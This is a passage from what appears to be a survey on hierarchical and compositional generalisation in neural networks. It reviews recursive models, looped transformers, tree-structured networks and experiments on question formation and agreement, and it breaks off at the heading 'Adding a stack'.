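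Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study the idea in its simplest form in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*. The model can write a *call*, which pauses the current text and starts a fresh one containing only the subproblem. When it writes a *return*, the fresh text disappears and only the answer goes back to the paused text. Calls can open further calls. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model, with room for S tokens at a time and S at least as long as the input, can solve any problem that takes up to 2^O(S) steps. Without calls, the model would need room for exponentially more tokens. For a computation of a million steps, each text needs room for the input plus a number of tokens proportional to log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20. The recursive method takes more time, because the calls may nest extremely deeply and the model may solve the same subproblem many times.

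They tried this on logical satisfiability puzzles and on Go positions on a 4 × 4 board, training the Go model on solutions from an exact search. On Go, the recursive model was more accurate than one that wrote everything into a single text, and it handled searches longer than those in training better. The search procedure fixed the structure of the calls here, and the model learned to reproduce that structure.

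A sub-call cannot use information missing from its context, even if its answer depends on it. Yang and colleagues note that recursion cannot help a model find one fact in a long document until the right part of the document is in front of it. They describe two remedies. The first shows every sub-call the original problem, which gives up some of the isolation. The second keeps the wording of the subproblem next to its answer in the caller's text. This matters when, for example, a model solving 2 + 3 × 4 wrongly sends off "2 + 3" and gets back only "5", because nothing in the text then shows that the 5 came from an addition. A span's vector in Grounded Latent Trees has room for that information, unlike a bare answer.

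### What isolation adds to training

Isolation may also change which rule a model learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two learners trained to predict the next token in the same recursive solutions. The recursive learner sees only the text of the current subproblem, while the chain-of-thought learner sees everything written so far. For example, when add(square(double(2)), 1) is evaluated modulo 10, the innermost call returns 4, the next returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the outermost returns 7. When the recursive learner works on the innermost call, it sees only double(2).

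On new problems like those in training, the recursive learner needed fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought learner caught up when given more data. On traces only modestly longer than in training, the chain-of-thought learner's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive learner stayed accurate on much longer traces. One shortcut that Yang and colleagues describe arises if the outermost step in every training problem happens to leave the inner result unchanged. A learner that sees the whole trace can then copy that result as its final answer. A recursive learner working on a subproblem cannot see results from outside it, so it cannot learn shortcuts that rely on them.

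They also prove that the chain-of-thought learner can represent the right rule. A transformer that reads the whole trace can work out which calls are still open, ignore the rest and apply the recursive rule, with a constant number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more weights. But their theory describes learning as picking the shortest rule that fits the training data, and a shortcut may be shorter than the right rule. This is a more precise form of the shortcut argument. It also rebuts the claim that a preference for simple rules makes very expressive networks safe, since that preference can lead to a rule that fails on new kinds of problems.

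### Can training override a soft bias?

The result is also awkward for soft methods. Suppose the right rule takes 100 bits to describe and a shortcut takes 60. Full isolation removes the shortcut. If a penalty amounts to adding bits to the shortcut's description, adding 30 still leaves the shortcut shorter, and training prefers the right rule only if the penalty adds more than 40. Nobody knows the size of this gap in advance.

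Experiments by Nandi and colleagues show signs of such a contest. They read trees off the penalised heads at every layer and compared them with the parser's. Agreement rose from near random at layer 1 to a peak at layer 12, where the penalty applied, and was back to near random at layer 16. Applying the penalty to the pretrained Sheared Llama as it continued training on BLLIP-LG raised its SyntaxGym score by only 1.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a model trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that what a model learns in large-scale pretraining is hard to change. If so, a soft bias has the least effect on large pretrained models, which most people use.

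They reply that the trees fade because the last layers have a different job. These layers use phrase vectors that follow the tree to compute a next-word prediction that does not, so the structure is no longer needed. It is also useful that the model can override the bias. On its own, the penalty could push the vectors on either side of a wrong split together until they carried no information, but the ordinary loss prevents this because it requires different vectors for different words. The penalty raised the average independence score from about 0.65 to 1.29 for true phrases and 0.98 for other spans, so it favoured phrases without making any span useless. Murty and colleagues make a related point that pronouns and the topic of a text link words across the tree, and a hard mask would cut these links.

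This reply is convincing for ordinary text, where a network needs more than the tree, but weaker for the longer traces of Yang and colleagues, where one shortcut is enough to make the answer wrong. A designer can still restrict only the part of the network where a shortcut would do the most damage. In the Differentiable Tree Machine, for example, the transformer can choose any sequence of steps, but training cannot change what each step does to a tree.

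## Is it the restricted view that improves generalisation?

Grounded Latent Trees restricts what its vectors can depend on, but it also differs from a transformer in other ways. It applies the same composition function at every level, has only four ways of combining sets of objects, and gives its words no position numbers. Any of these could explain part of its 96.1% accuracy on CLOSURE.

### Taking Grounded Latent Trees apart

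Bogin and colleagues retrained their model with one part changed at a time. The table gives accuracy on development questions, which are separate from the test set. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the score varied between training runs.

| Version | CLEVR | CLOSURE | Questions written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.1% | 96.1% ± 2.7 | 75.8% |
| Words see the whole question | 98.9% | 87.5% ± 12.1 | 76.1% |
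| Span vectors from a sequential encoder | 97.7% | 83.5% ± 0.5 | 75.8% |
| Visual and Skip modules only | 98.9% | 91.8% ± 10.1 | 76.3% |
| Visual module only | 99.0% | 83.8% ± 1.8 | 72.0% |

Only the second row is a direct test of the restricted view. In that row, the words pass through one attention layer before the model fills its chart, so the vector for "red" can depend on the entire question. The tree, the composition function and the modules stay the same. Accuracy on CLOSURE falls by 8.6 points, but the runs vary widely. Three runs at 93.5% and a fourth at 69.5% would give almost exactly this mean and spread. If each figure averages four runs, as the model's test scores do, the gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could plausibly be due to chance.

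The sequential encoder keeps the restricted access but removes composition. For each span, a recurrent network reads only the span's words, in both directions, and its output becomes the span's vector, so the vector for "the red cube" no longer comes from the vectors of shorter phrases. The score drops by 12.6 points, with hardly any variation between runs, so restricting access is not enough without composition. Bogin and colleagues mention that these runs were more prone to overfitting, which may account for some of the drop.

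With the Visual module alone, the model keeps both restricted access and composition, but still loses 12.3 points. The Visual module can do several steps of reasoning at once, which the simpler modules cannot. Even in the full model, one of 25 CLOSURE errors examined came from this module merging an intersection with a search for objects of the same shape.

Some of the design also reflects knowledge of the task. Bogin and colleagues added Intersection and Union for CLEVR, and without them the model averages 91.8% on CLOSURE, again with a wide spread. The Visual module takes its reference objects from the right-hand part of a phrase, as in "left of" plus "the red sphere", because CLEVR's questions mostly branch to the right. Using the left-hand part instead substantially lowered accuracy on both datasets. The researchers also deleted words such as "the" and "of" from the questions to save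 time and memory. A single run with those words left in scored 93.2%.

In these experiments, the restricted view accounts for at most about 9 points of the 24-point lead over MAC, and at least as much comes from composition and from weak operations. LeAR gave a similar result on CFQ, where adding sentence context lowered the score by 3 points and removing the tree from the span vectors lowered it by 60. On questions written by people, the restricted view made no measurable difference.

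### How good were the baselines?

A hierarchical network's advantage also depends on how well the networks it is compared with were trained. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) evaluated transformers on several compositional tests and found large gains from changes unrelated to phrase structure.

On COGS, the original transformer scored 35%. It was trained with *early stopping*, which ends training once the score on held-out sentences of the familiar kind stops improving. That score reaches almost 100% early, while accuracy on new kinds of sentence is still rising. Turning off early stopping in the original code raised accuracy on the new kinds to 65%. Csordás and colleagues reached 81% with a few more adjustments, such as a fixed learning rate and smaller position vectors relative to the word vectors. The original set-up was so unstable that changing its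 random seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

They also changed how the network represents word order. Attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer needs a *position encoding*. An *absolute* encoding gives each word's position in the sequence, and a *relative* encoding gives the distance between each pair of words. With absolute encodings, the network learns to stop at the positions where training outputs stopped, so it does badly on longer outputs. On a version of SCAN with training outputs of up to 26 symbols and longer ones at test, accuracy was 30% with absolute encodings, 72% with relative ones, and 100% with relative encodings and the same weights in every layer. With the original limit of 22 symbols, no version exceeded 20%. About 80% of that test set consists of combinations missing from the training data, so length is not the only difficulty.

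Position encodings may also explain part of the transformer's score of 2.9% on the arithmetic test of Bogin and colleagues, where the transformer tied operators to their positions. Bogin and colleagues compared their model only with a standard transformer.

In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) varied the design more systematically. They trained small transformers from scratch on twelve datasets, half of them simple algorithmic tasks such as addition. The table shows one sequence of changes, each added to the ones above it. A *copy decoder* can copy a symbol straight from the input to the output. In PCFG, a dataset by Hupkes and colleagues, the network must carry out nested instructions on lists, such as copying a list and then reversing it.

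| Design | Average of 12 datasets | Addition, longer numbers | PCFG, new combinations | COGS | SCAN, new uses of "jump" | CFQ, one compositional split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 13.7% | 0.5% | 43.4% | 17.7% | 0.3% | 30.4% |
| Relative positions | 34.6% | 97.8% | 37.4% | 15.9% | 1.0% | 31.1% |
| Copy decoder | 40.3% | 97.7% | 52.7% | 51.1% | 1.0% | 29.5% |
| More and larger layers | 46.4% | 95.7% | 77.0% | 46.2% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
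| Shared weights | 52.7% | 99.1% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 0.2% | 32.7% |

All of these gains came without restricted access, but they varied by task. Relative positions greatly improved results on addition but did not help on COGS. No change helped with "jump" or CFQ. Csordás and colleagues averaged 20% on CFQ's compositional splits whatever design they chose, compared with 19% in earlier work. Better training and position encodings therefore can't explain LeAR's 90.9% on those splits.

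They also do not explain the results on new sentence structures in COGS. Ontañón and colleagues got 0% on all three structural tests with their best design that writes out the logical formula. They then changed the output but kept the encoder an unrestricted transformer. The network labelled each word with five tags, one of which identified the word's parent in a tree, and a fixed procedure assembled the formula from the tags. This raised the overall score to 78.4% and the structural scores to 30% for phrases that move to the subject, 23% for nested clauses and 68% for nested prepositional phrases. As with Herzig and Berant's parser, tying the output to the words of the sentence gave part of the benefit of hierarchy without restricting the network's access to its input.

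Small implementation details mattered too. When Ontañón and colleagues rebuilt their transformer in another library, they could not reproduce some results until they matched the original's initial weights and the placement of one normalisation step. Sinha and colleagues cite later work in which transformers that generate text from left to right did best on SCAN and copying tasks without position encoding. A difference of a few points between two architectures, each tested in a single configuration, is therefore weak evidence about the architectures.

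### The same weights at every level

Grounded Latent Trees uses the same composition function for spans of every length, whereas a standard transformer has separate weights in each layer. Csordás and colleagues explain why separate weights might make it harder to recombine operations. If a network learns to carry out successive operations in successive layers, each layer learns only the operations that came up at its stage during training. If "reverse" always came first in training and "copy" second, the early layers would learn to reverse and the later layers to copy, and the network could not do them in the opposite order. With shared weights, every operation is available at every step.

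A transformer that reuses its layers is a *looped transformer*. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines it by the update

h_{r+1} = F(h_r)

where h_r contains the vectors for all positions after r passes and F is the same stack of layers each time. Every position can still attend to every position that an ordinary transformer would allow, so looping does not restrict access at all.

The early evidence for shared weights was mixed. Sharing weights raised the score of Csordás and colleagues' relative-position transformer from 89% to 96% on new combinations in PCFG, but lowered it from 81% to 77% on COGS. Ontañón and colleagues also concluded that sharing seemed to hurt on COGS.

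Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner test in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. To answer who is married to the performer of "Imagine", a network has to look up the performer, John Lennon, and then Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono. A standard transformer does the first lookup in its early layers and the second in later ones. If training has stored the fact about Lennon's wife only in the early layers, the later layers cannot use it.

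The experiment used an artificial world of 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all the single facts and 273,600 two-step questions, but those questions drew on only 95% of the facts. Almost 2,000 test questions chained together facts from the other 5%. This is a strict test of systematic generalisation, because the network had seen each of these facts alone but never as a step in a chain.

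An ordinary transformer with eight layers never scored above zero, however long it trained, while a looped transformer that ran its four layers twice learned to answer the questions. Both networks perform eight layers of computation and let each position see all earlier ones. Running the four layers four times instead of twice reduced the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000.

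The eight-layer transformer also failed where the explanation predicts, at the second lookup. When Kohli and colleagues read out its prediction at each layer on the test questions, they could often recover the middle entity (Lennon, in the example), so the first lookup had worked. This is the best evidence that reusing weights can produce systematic generalisation by itself. The eight-layer network had more weights, so a shortage of capacity does not explain its failure.

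A network that succeeds beyond its training data may still not compute every step. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two kinds of looped transformer on chains of up to 11 steps and tested them on longer ones. In one kind, the result of step k appeared at the position of the k-th relation, and the network computed it from that relation and the previous result. To check whether later steps depended on these intermediate results, they took 64 questions of 14 steps and replaced the vectors at an early position with those from a question that began with a different entity. In 73.4% of cases, the final answer changed to the one implied by the new intermediate result.

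The network could see the whole chain up to each position, yet it learned a computation much like phrase-by-phrase composition. It became less reliable on very long chains because it rarely corrected its errors. Liang and colleagues also found that, on some tasks, networks solved long problems correctly without representing every intermediate result, so they had exploited some regularity in the task. Kohli and colleagues found that too many passes can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, which they call *overthinking*. The underlying problem is that a single fixed update may stop being useful far beyond the trained depth, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several designs that address it.

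Shared weights are not enough for generalisation either. On COGITAO, a looped transformer that also learned when to stop solved 81% of puzzles with familiar pairs of transformations but 0.1% of those with an unseen pair. When Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained on pairs and tested on sequences of three, this network solved 7.2% of puzzles, and a transformer without loops that they had adapted to grids solved 8.3%. A likely reason Kohli and colleagues got a different result is that their training data contained hundreds of thousands of combinations, while each COGITAO network saw about ten.

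### Leaving values unchanged

To compute 2 + 3 × 4, a network has to keep the 2 intact while it works out 3 × 4. In Grounded Latent Trees this happens automatically, because the cell for "2" never changes once the model has filled it. A transformer updates the vectors at all positions in every layer, so it has to learn to preserve what it is not yet using.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, built a transformer that can do this easily. All its layers share the same weights, and it has at least as many layers as the longest chain of dependent operations. Each position also has a *copy gate*:

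h_new = g · u + (1 − g) · h_old

Here u is the layer's candidate update, and g is a number between 0 and 1 for each element of the vector, computed from what the position has attended to. If g is 0, the old value passes through unchanged. The gate's bias starts at −3, which makes g about 0.05, so an untrained network copies nearly everything.

The last component, *geometric attention*, favours the nearest match. The network first computes a probability P that each position is relevant, and then multiplies it by the probability that no closer position is:

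attention to j = P_j × Π (1 − P_k), over all positions k closer than j

If two positions both have a P of 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This is a mild limit on access, but it depends on distance and content, not on phrase structure.

Csordás and colleagues tested the design on three tasks, training it only on final answers. In *table lookup*, the network applies a series of random functions to one of eight symbols, with the functions listed either in the order they are applied or in reverse. Training used up to 5 functions in a row, and testing used 9 or 10. The other two tasks have nested brackets: arithmetic modulo 10, such as ((4*7)+2), and ListOps, which takes operations such as the maximum or median of a list. For these, training expressions were up to 5 levels deep, and test expressions were 7 or 8 levels deep.

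| Model | Table lookup | Table lookup, reversed | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with shared weights | 13% | 12% | 47% | 74% |
| The same with relative positions | 23% | 13% | 77% | 79% |
| Neural Data Router | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

In the ablations on table lookup, the network generalised well in both orders only when it had the gate, geometric attention and enough layers. Geometric attention without the gate scored 16% and 15% in the two orders, barely above the 12.5% expected from random guessing. The gate with ordinary relative positions scored 99% in one order and 19% in the other. With 12 layers the network was almost perfect, but with 10 it scored 75% and 62%, and with 8 it scored 23% and 24%. All of these networks solved problems of the training length, so testing only at that length would have hidden the differences.

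On ListOps, the trained network evaluated the innermost operations first. Their arguments attended to their operators, the result appeared at the operator's position, and the next level began only after that. The network learned to delay each step until its inputs were ready, as restricted access would have forced it to do.

The Neural Data Router's success also qualifies Pruthi and colleagues' finding that their direct models scored 0% on unseen sequences of random substitution tables. An unrestricted network can evidently apply random tables one after another in a single pass if its design makes this easy. However, Pruthi and colleagues used strings of letters and held back particular sequences of tables, while the Neural Data Router had to handle more steps than in training, so its results are evidence of productivity more than of systematicity. Its design also reflects knowledge of the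 tasks, since people set the number of layers from the depth of the problems.

### A hierarchy of speeds

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore lab Sapient published in June 2025, is hierarchical in a different sense. It has two recurrent modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, which take turns updating a shared state. This design does not limit what a phrase can depend on, so the model is not further evidence for the kind of hierarchy discussed here. With 27 million weights, it reportedly scored 41% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver must work out from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid.

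ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested what produced this score. According to its report *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which is impressive for its size. But when ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score on the public puzzles was within about 5 points of the original. The original also did more computation, which may explain some of that gap.

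Most of the gain came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back into it for refinement. One round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered mainly in training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass at test time. Later work also suggests that the two-module structure was not the main source of the gain. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) uses a single network of about 7 million weights and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) leaves the two-module structure out of its analysis because earlier ablations had found that it was not the core factor.

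These results favour repeated use of the same weights over a division into levels. They are weak evidence about systematic generalisation, however, because the Hierarchical Reasoning Model trains on the worked examples of the puzzles it must later solve. It identifies each puzzle by a code and cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it has not seen. When the testers trained it only on the examples from the 400 target puzzles, without the 560 other tasks in its usual training set, it still scored 31%. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the Tiny Recursive Model has the same dependence on codes, and attributes 10.75 points of the model's score to voting over 1,000 attempts.

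### Trees without grammar

If tree-shaped networks benefited from following the phrases of a sentence, a tree that ignored the phrases should do worse. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared five kinds of tree on ten tasks, including topic classification and translation. The networks composed words with a *tree LSTM*, a recurrent unit that merges the vectors of two parts. Some trees came from a parser, some were chosen by the network itself, and the rest were trivial. A *balanced* tree splits the sentence in half repeatedly, and a *right-branching* tree merges the last two words, then adds the others one at a time from right to left.

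The table shows results for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, translating English into Chinese, and reproducing the input sentence. Results for the last two are BLEU scores. In each cell, the first number is the result when each word starts with its own vector, and the second is the result when the word vectors come from a recurrent network that has read the whole sentence.

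| Tree | Inference, accuracy | Translation | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a parser | 81.3% / 82.8% | 19.1 / 22.2 | 44.3 / 72.9 |
| Learned by the network | 80.4% / 82.9% | 17.4 / 22.3 | 39.5 / 75.3 |
| Balanced | 81.1% / 82.6% | 19.0 / 22.3 | 49.4 / 76.0 |
| Right-branching | 81.0% / 82.8% | 19.7 / 23.1 | 54.7 / 80.4 |

On the inference task, the right-branching tree scored 81.0% without sentence context and 82.8% with it, the same as the parser's tree. Across the ten tasks, the trivial trees matched or beat the parser's trees and the learned ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to how far words are from the top of the tree. In a balanced tree, every word is only a few steps from the top, so little information is lost. In a right-branching tree, the first words are closest to the top, which helps a network that writes its output from left to right. When the researchers generated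 random trees of varying depth for three tasks, the shallower ones generally did better.

The second number in each cell shows results with sentence context added to the words, which breaks the restricted view. Adding context helped on most tasks, sometimes by a large margin, though the extra recurrent network also adds weights, which may explain some of the gain. So on ordinary tasks, restricting access hurt performance, and the parser's phrase structure helped no more than a trivial tree did.

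But Shi and colleagues did not use compositional splits. A network can classify the topic of a news story with almost any tree, but it will get 2 + 3 × 4 wrong if it combines 2 and 3 first. The result undermines claims that tree-shaped networks do well on ordinary language because they follow its grammar, but it doesn't show whether the right tree helps a network generalise to new combinations.

### Varying only what the network can see

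Two experiments from earlier sections come closer to isolating the effect of the restricted view. In the study by Bahdanau and colleagues with letters and digits, the tree and the chain used the same kinds of module, but only the chain passed the result for the first character to the module for the second. Yang, Li and colleagues gave two learners the same recursive solutions and varied how much of the text each could see. In both experiments, only the version with the narrower view generalised well.

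The wider view let a network exploit links between one part of the problem and something outside that part, such as the link between a character and the only other character it appeared with in the training questions. Hiding the context removes these links, and the other explanations in this section do not account for the difference. Shared weights, for example, would not have stopped a network from treating two characters that always occurred together as a single unit.

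CLEVR contains similar regularities, since some kinds of question only pick out objects by position. In Grounded Latent Trees, however, the weak modules and the composed vectors already block many shortcuts, which leaves fewer for the restricted view to block. Shortcuts could also explain the wide spread between runs when words could see the whole question, if some runs found a shortcut through the context and others did not. But the version with only the Visual and Skip modules varied almost as much with the restriction in place, so instability alone does not identify the cause. Testing whether shortcuts are the cause would take many more training runs of each version, with a check in each run of whether the vector for a phrase changes when the rest of the question does.

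## Do unrestricted networks learn hierarchical computation by themselves?

Restricted access stops a network from learning shortcuts that rely on the rest of the input. Designers need that protection only if unrestricted networks tend to learn shortcuts when a hierarchical rule would fit the data just as well. To find out, researchers train networks on ambiguous data, which fit both a hierarchical rule and a rule about word order, then test them on sentences where the rules give different results.

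### Two ways to form a question

The standard example is turning a statement into a question, the task on which tree regularisation had its largest effect. A network can turn "my walrus does move" into "does my walrus move?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, but only the second rule requires finding the main clause. The rules give different results when another clause's auxiliary comes before the main clause's. From "my walrus who doesn't sing does move", the main-clause rule produces "does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces "doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", which is ungrammatical.

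Noam Chomsky made this example famous. He argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet all English speakers end up with the main-clause rule, so people must have an innate bias towards hierarchy. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and some dispute how rare such sentences are. With a neural network, the experimenter can leave these sentences out of the training data.

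McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, built the dataset that most later researchers have used. A small grammar with 68 words generates the sentences, and a marker at the end of each one indicates whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. Sentences like the one about the singing walrus appear in training only with the copy marker, and the test requires the network to turn them into questions.

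The usual score is the share of questions that begin with the right auxiliary, because networks often make unrelated mistakes later in the question. Nearly all the networks began their questions with one of the two auxiliaries in the statement, so a score near 0% means that a network has learned the first-auxiliary rule rather than nothing.

### A consistent preference only with correct trees

McCoy and colleagues tested nine recurrent designs, combining three kinds of recurrent unit with three attention settings, and trained each 100 times from different random starting points. Two mostly followed the main-clause rule, six mostly moved the first auxiliary, and one did not learn the training task. Scores also varied widely between runs of the same design, from 17% to 90% for one of the two that favoured the main-clause rule.

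A second task, the present-tense task that Nandi and colleagues also used, showed that even these two designs had no general bias towards hierarchy. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule gives "swims", to agree with "zebra", and the word-order rule gives "swim", to agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". All nine designs overwhelmingly used the nearest noun.

Only one network followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. It composed its vectors along a correct parse tree supplied by McCoy and colleagues, and generated its output along a tree. It got 69% of the test questions entirely right, while every other design scored close to 0%. When the researchers replaced the correct trees with right-branching ones, the network no longer preferred the hierarchical rule. An ordinary recurrent network that received the correct structure as brackets in its input stayed below 50%. The ON-LSTM,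 a network designed to infer its own tree, scored 5%.

Shi and colleagues found that trivial trees worked as well as grammatical ones on ordinary language tasks. These results show that the correct tree does matter when the training data fit more than one rule and the test requires a particular one. The tree network still learned the first-auxiliary rule perfectly when the training data clearly supported it, so it was not limited to the hierarchical rule.

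### A counting rule

A test that distinguishes only two rules can mislead if a network has learned a third. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) concluded that transformers are biased towards hierarchical rules, based on networks trained on four nine-letter sequences. The network had to output one letter for each sequence, such as b for aaaabaaaa. The hierarchical rule treats the sequence as matching pairs nested around a centre and outputs the middle letter. A rule based on letter order outputs the fifth letter. Wilson and Frank (2023) pointed out in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* that outputting the rarest letter also gives the right answer.

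In the original test the odd letter was always in the middle, so the hierarchical rule and the counting rule gave the same answers. Wilson and Frank moved the odd letter to other positions. In abaaa, for example, the middle and fifth letters are both a, but the rarest is b. They then made the training data more like language by generating sequences of different lengths from a recursive grammar, making shorter sequences more common, and putting brackets around each nested part. The table shows how many of 100 transformers followed the counting rule on every test item.

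| Training data | Transformers that always followed the counting rule |
|---|---|
| Four sequences of nine letters | 79% |
| 40 sequences of different lengths | 100% |
| The same with brackets | 70% |
| 40 sequences, mostly short | 95% |
| The same with brackets | 18% |

No transformer followed the hierarchical rule on every item in any version, even with brackets, when the network only had to pick the letter with a bracket on each side. The result is weak evidence about how transformers learn language, because forty strings made of two letters are very different from English. But the concern about unnoticed rules also applies to the question task. A network could get many of the test questions right by skipping any auxiliary straight after "who" or "that", without identifying the main clause.

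### Depth and simple language

Pretrained networks do better on the question task. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) reports that, in earlier work, T5 and BART followed the main-clause rule after fine-tuning on the ambiguous data, while similar networks without pretraining did not. Ordinary text contains sentences that distinguish hierarchical rules from word-order rules, so the question is what a network needs in order to learn a preference for hierarchical rules from them.

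Mueller and Linzen first compared versions of T5 all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding weights through extra layers raised accuracy far more than adding them through longer vectors, with fitted slopes of 0.70 and 0.13 respectively. Mueller and Linzen suggest that a deep network can build larger phrases in higher layers, but they did not test this.

They then pretrained their own networks on transcripts of adults speaking to children and on Wikipedia. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the right auxiliary, with the standard deviation over five fine-tuning runs.

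| Layers in encoder and in decoder | Speech to children, 5 million words | Wikipedia, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% ± 5 | 8% ± 1 |
| 4 | 58% ± 5 | 35% ± 8 |
| 8 | 73% ± 4 | 46% ± 10 |
| 16 | 70% ± 6 | 48% ± 8 |

Speech to children has simpler sentences and fewer different words, and either difference could explain its advantage. Networks needed about 100 million words of general web text, or a billion words of Wikipedia, to get more than half of the questions right. Adding speech to children to 100 million words of Wikipedia did not help, as the score was 20% with it and 27% without. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each network only once, so the standard deviations do not include differences between pretraining runs. Those differences may be large, since 100 million words of Wikipedia gave a lower score than the 10 million in the table.

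Later work has found the same slow progress on small amounts of text. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that transformers trained on as few as 10 million words scored above chance in every main category of its test, although the training text contained no direct evidence for the correct rules. They were still close to chance after 100 million words on questions formed from sentences with object relative clauses, such as "the dog that the boy is chasing".

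Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether a network that has learned hierarchical agreement in one language applies it to another. They trained transformers on 50 million tokens of a first language, with or without sentences that reveal the hierarchical rule, and then on 50 million tokens of English without such sentences. They measured how often the models preferred sentences like "dogs on the donkey play" to "dogs on the donkey plays", where guessing would give 50%. When the first language was also English, the revealing sentences raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5%. They raised it by 1.7 points when the first language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese.

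Even the English gain depended on shared vocabulary. When the researchers used English in both phases but gave its words different code numbers in the second, the transfer failed. The networks had apparently learned how particular words behave rather than a general preference for hierarchy.

### Training long after the score stops rising

Transformers failed early tests partly because researchers stopped training them too soon. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps on the question and tense tasks, with ten random starting points for each depth. Accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levelled off early, which is where earlier researchers had stopped. At that point, the networks with the best depth averaged less than 40% on the new questions and less than 50% on the new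 tense sentences. By the end of training, they averaged nearly 90% on the questions and nearly 80% on the tense sentences.

In this pattern, called *grokking*, a network starts to generalise long after it has mastered its training data. Csordás and colleagues saw a similar effect on COGS, where turning off early stopping improved their results.

With long training, most medium-depth runs passed 80% accuracy, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely did. Earlier researchers had used transformers with one to three layers or with twelve, so depth may also explain some of their failures. The result also depends on details of the set-up. The ordinary four-layer transformers that Nandi and colleagues used as a baseline trained for even longer, but on average got fewer than half of the questions right.

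### Learning to predict every word

The transformers that failed had also been trained differently from those that succeeded. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five runs each. In *language modelling*, the network predicts every word of the statement and then every word of the question. Under two of the other objectives, it reads the statement and predicts only the question. Under the remaining two, it chooses the right auxiliary from a list or fills in blanks.

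Almost all the networks scored close to 100% on familiar kinds of sentence. Only those trained on language modelling did well on new kinds in all five tasks, averaging about 76% on both English questions and tense. On every task, at least one language-modelling run reached 100%. Ahuja and colleagues also varied the size of the networks trained on the other objectives. The best alternative to language modelling averaged 60% on English questions, and three of its five runs reached 100%.

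Their explanation is that predicting a whole sentence requires a model of how all its words depend on one another, and a hierarchical grammar may be the simplest such model. To test this, they wrote hierarchical and word-order grammars for sentences such as "my zebra by the yak swims" and scored each grammar G on the training data D with Bayes' rule:

log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant

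The first term is higher for grammars with fewer and shorter rules, and the second is higher for grammars that make the observed sentences more likely. The researchers compared these grammars with two extreme ones, one that lists every sentence pattern (a sequence of word types, such as determiner, noun, verb) and one that lets any type of word follow any other. In the table, numbers closer to zero are better.

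| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word order | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of all patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word after any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar has the best total. It reuses its relative-clause rules wherever such clauses occur, so it needs 38 rules, compared with 63 for the word-order grammar. With only 12 patterns, there is too little structure to justify a stricter grammar, and the loosest one has the best total. The results for transformers trained on the two datasets were consistent with this. On sentences where the hierarchical and word-order rules give different verb forms, the transformers made the verb agree with its subject almost every time after training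 on 120 patterns and about half the time after training on 12.

This supports the claim that a bias towards simple rules can lead an unrestricted network to learn a hierarchical rule, but only if the data are varied enough to make that rule the simplest. The evidence is a correlation over two datasets and a handful of grammars. Ahuja and colleagues say this correlation does not show whether the networks contain anything like these grammars.

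They also found that a network can hold both rules at once. After 15,000 training steps, a language model got 30% of the new questions right. Switching off some of its attention heads, without changing any weights, left a smaller network that got 100% right. They used 1% of the test questions to choose which heads to keep. A different choice of heads gave a network that got 0% on the new questions and 100% on familiar sentences, just as the first-auxiliary rule would. The same procedure gave only 25% on untrained networks, so switching off heads did not create the rules.

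The first-auxiliary version remained at the end of training, when the full network mostly followed the main-clause rule. It disappeared only when the training data included questions that contradicted it. An unrestricted network can therefore get a high test score and still contain the shortcut. Restricted access would prevent many shortcuts from forming.

### Adding a stack

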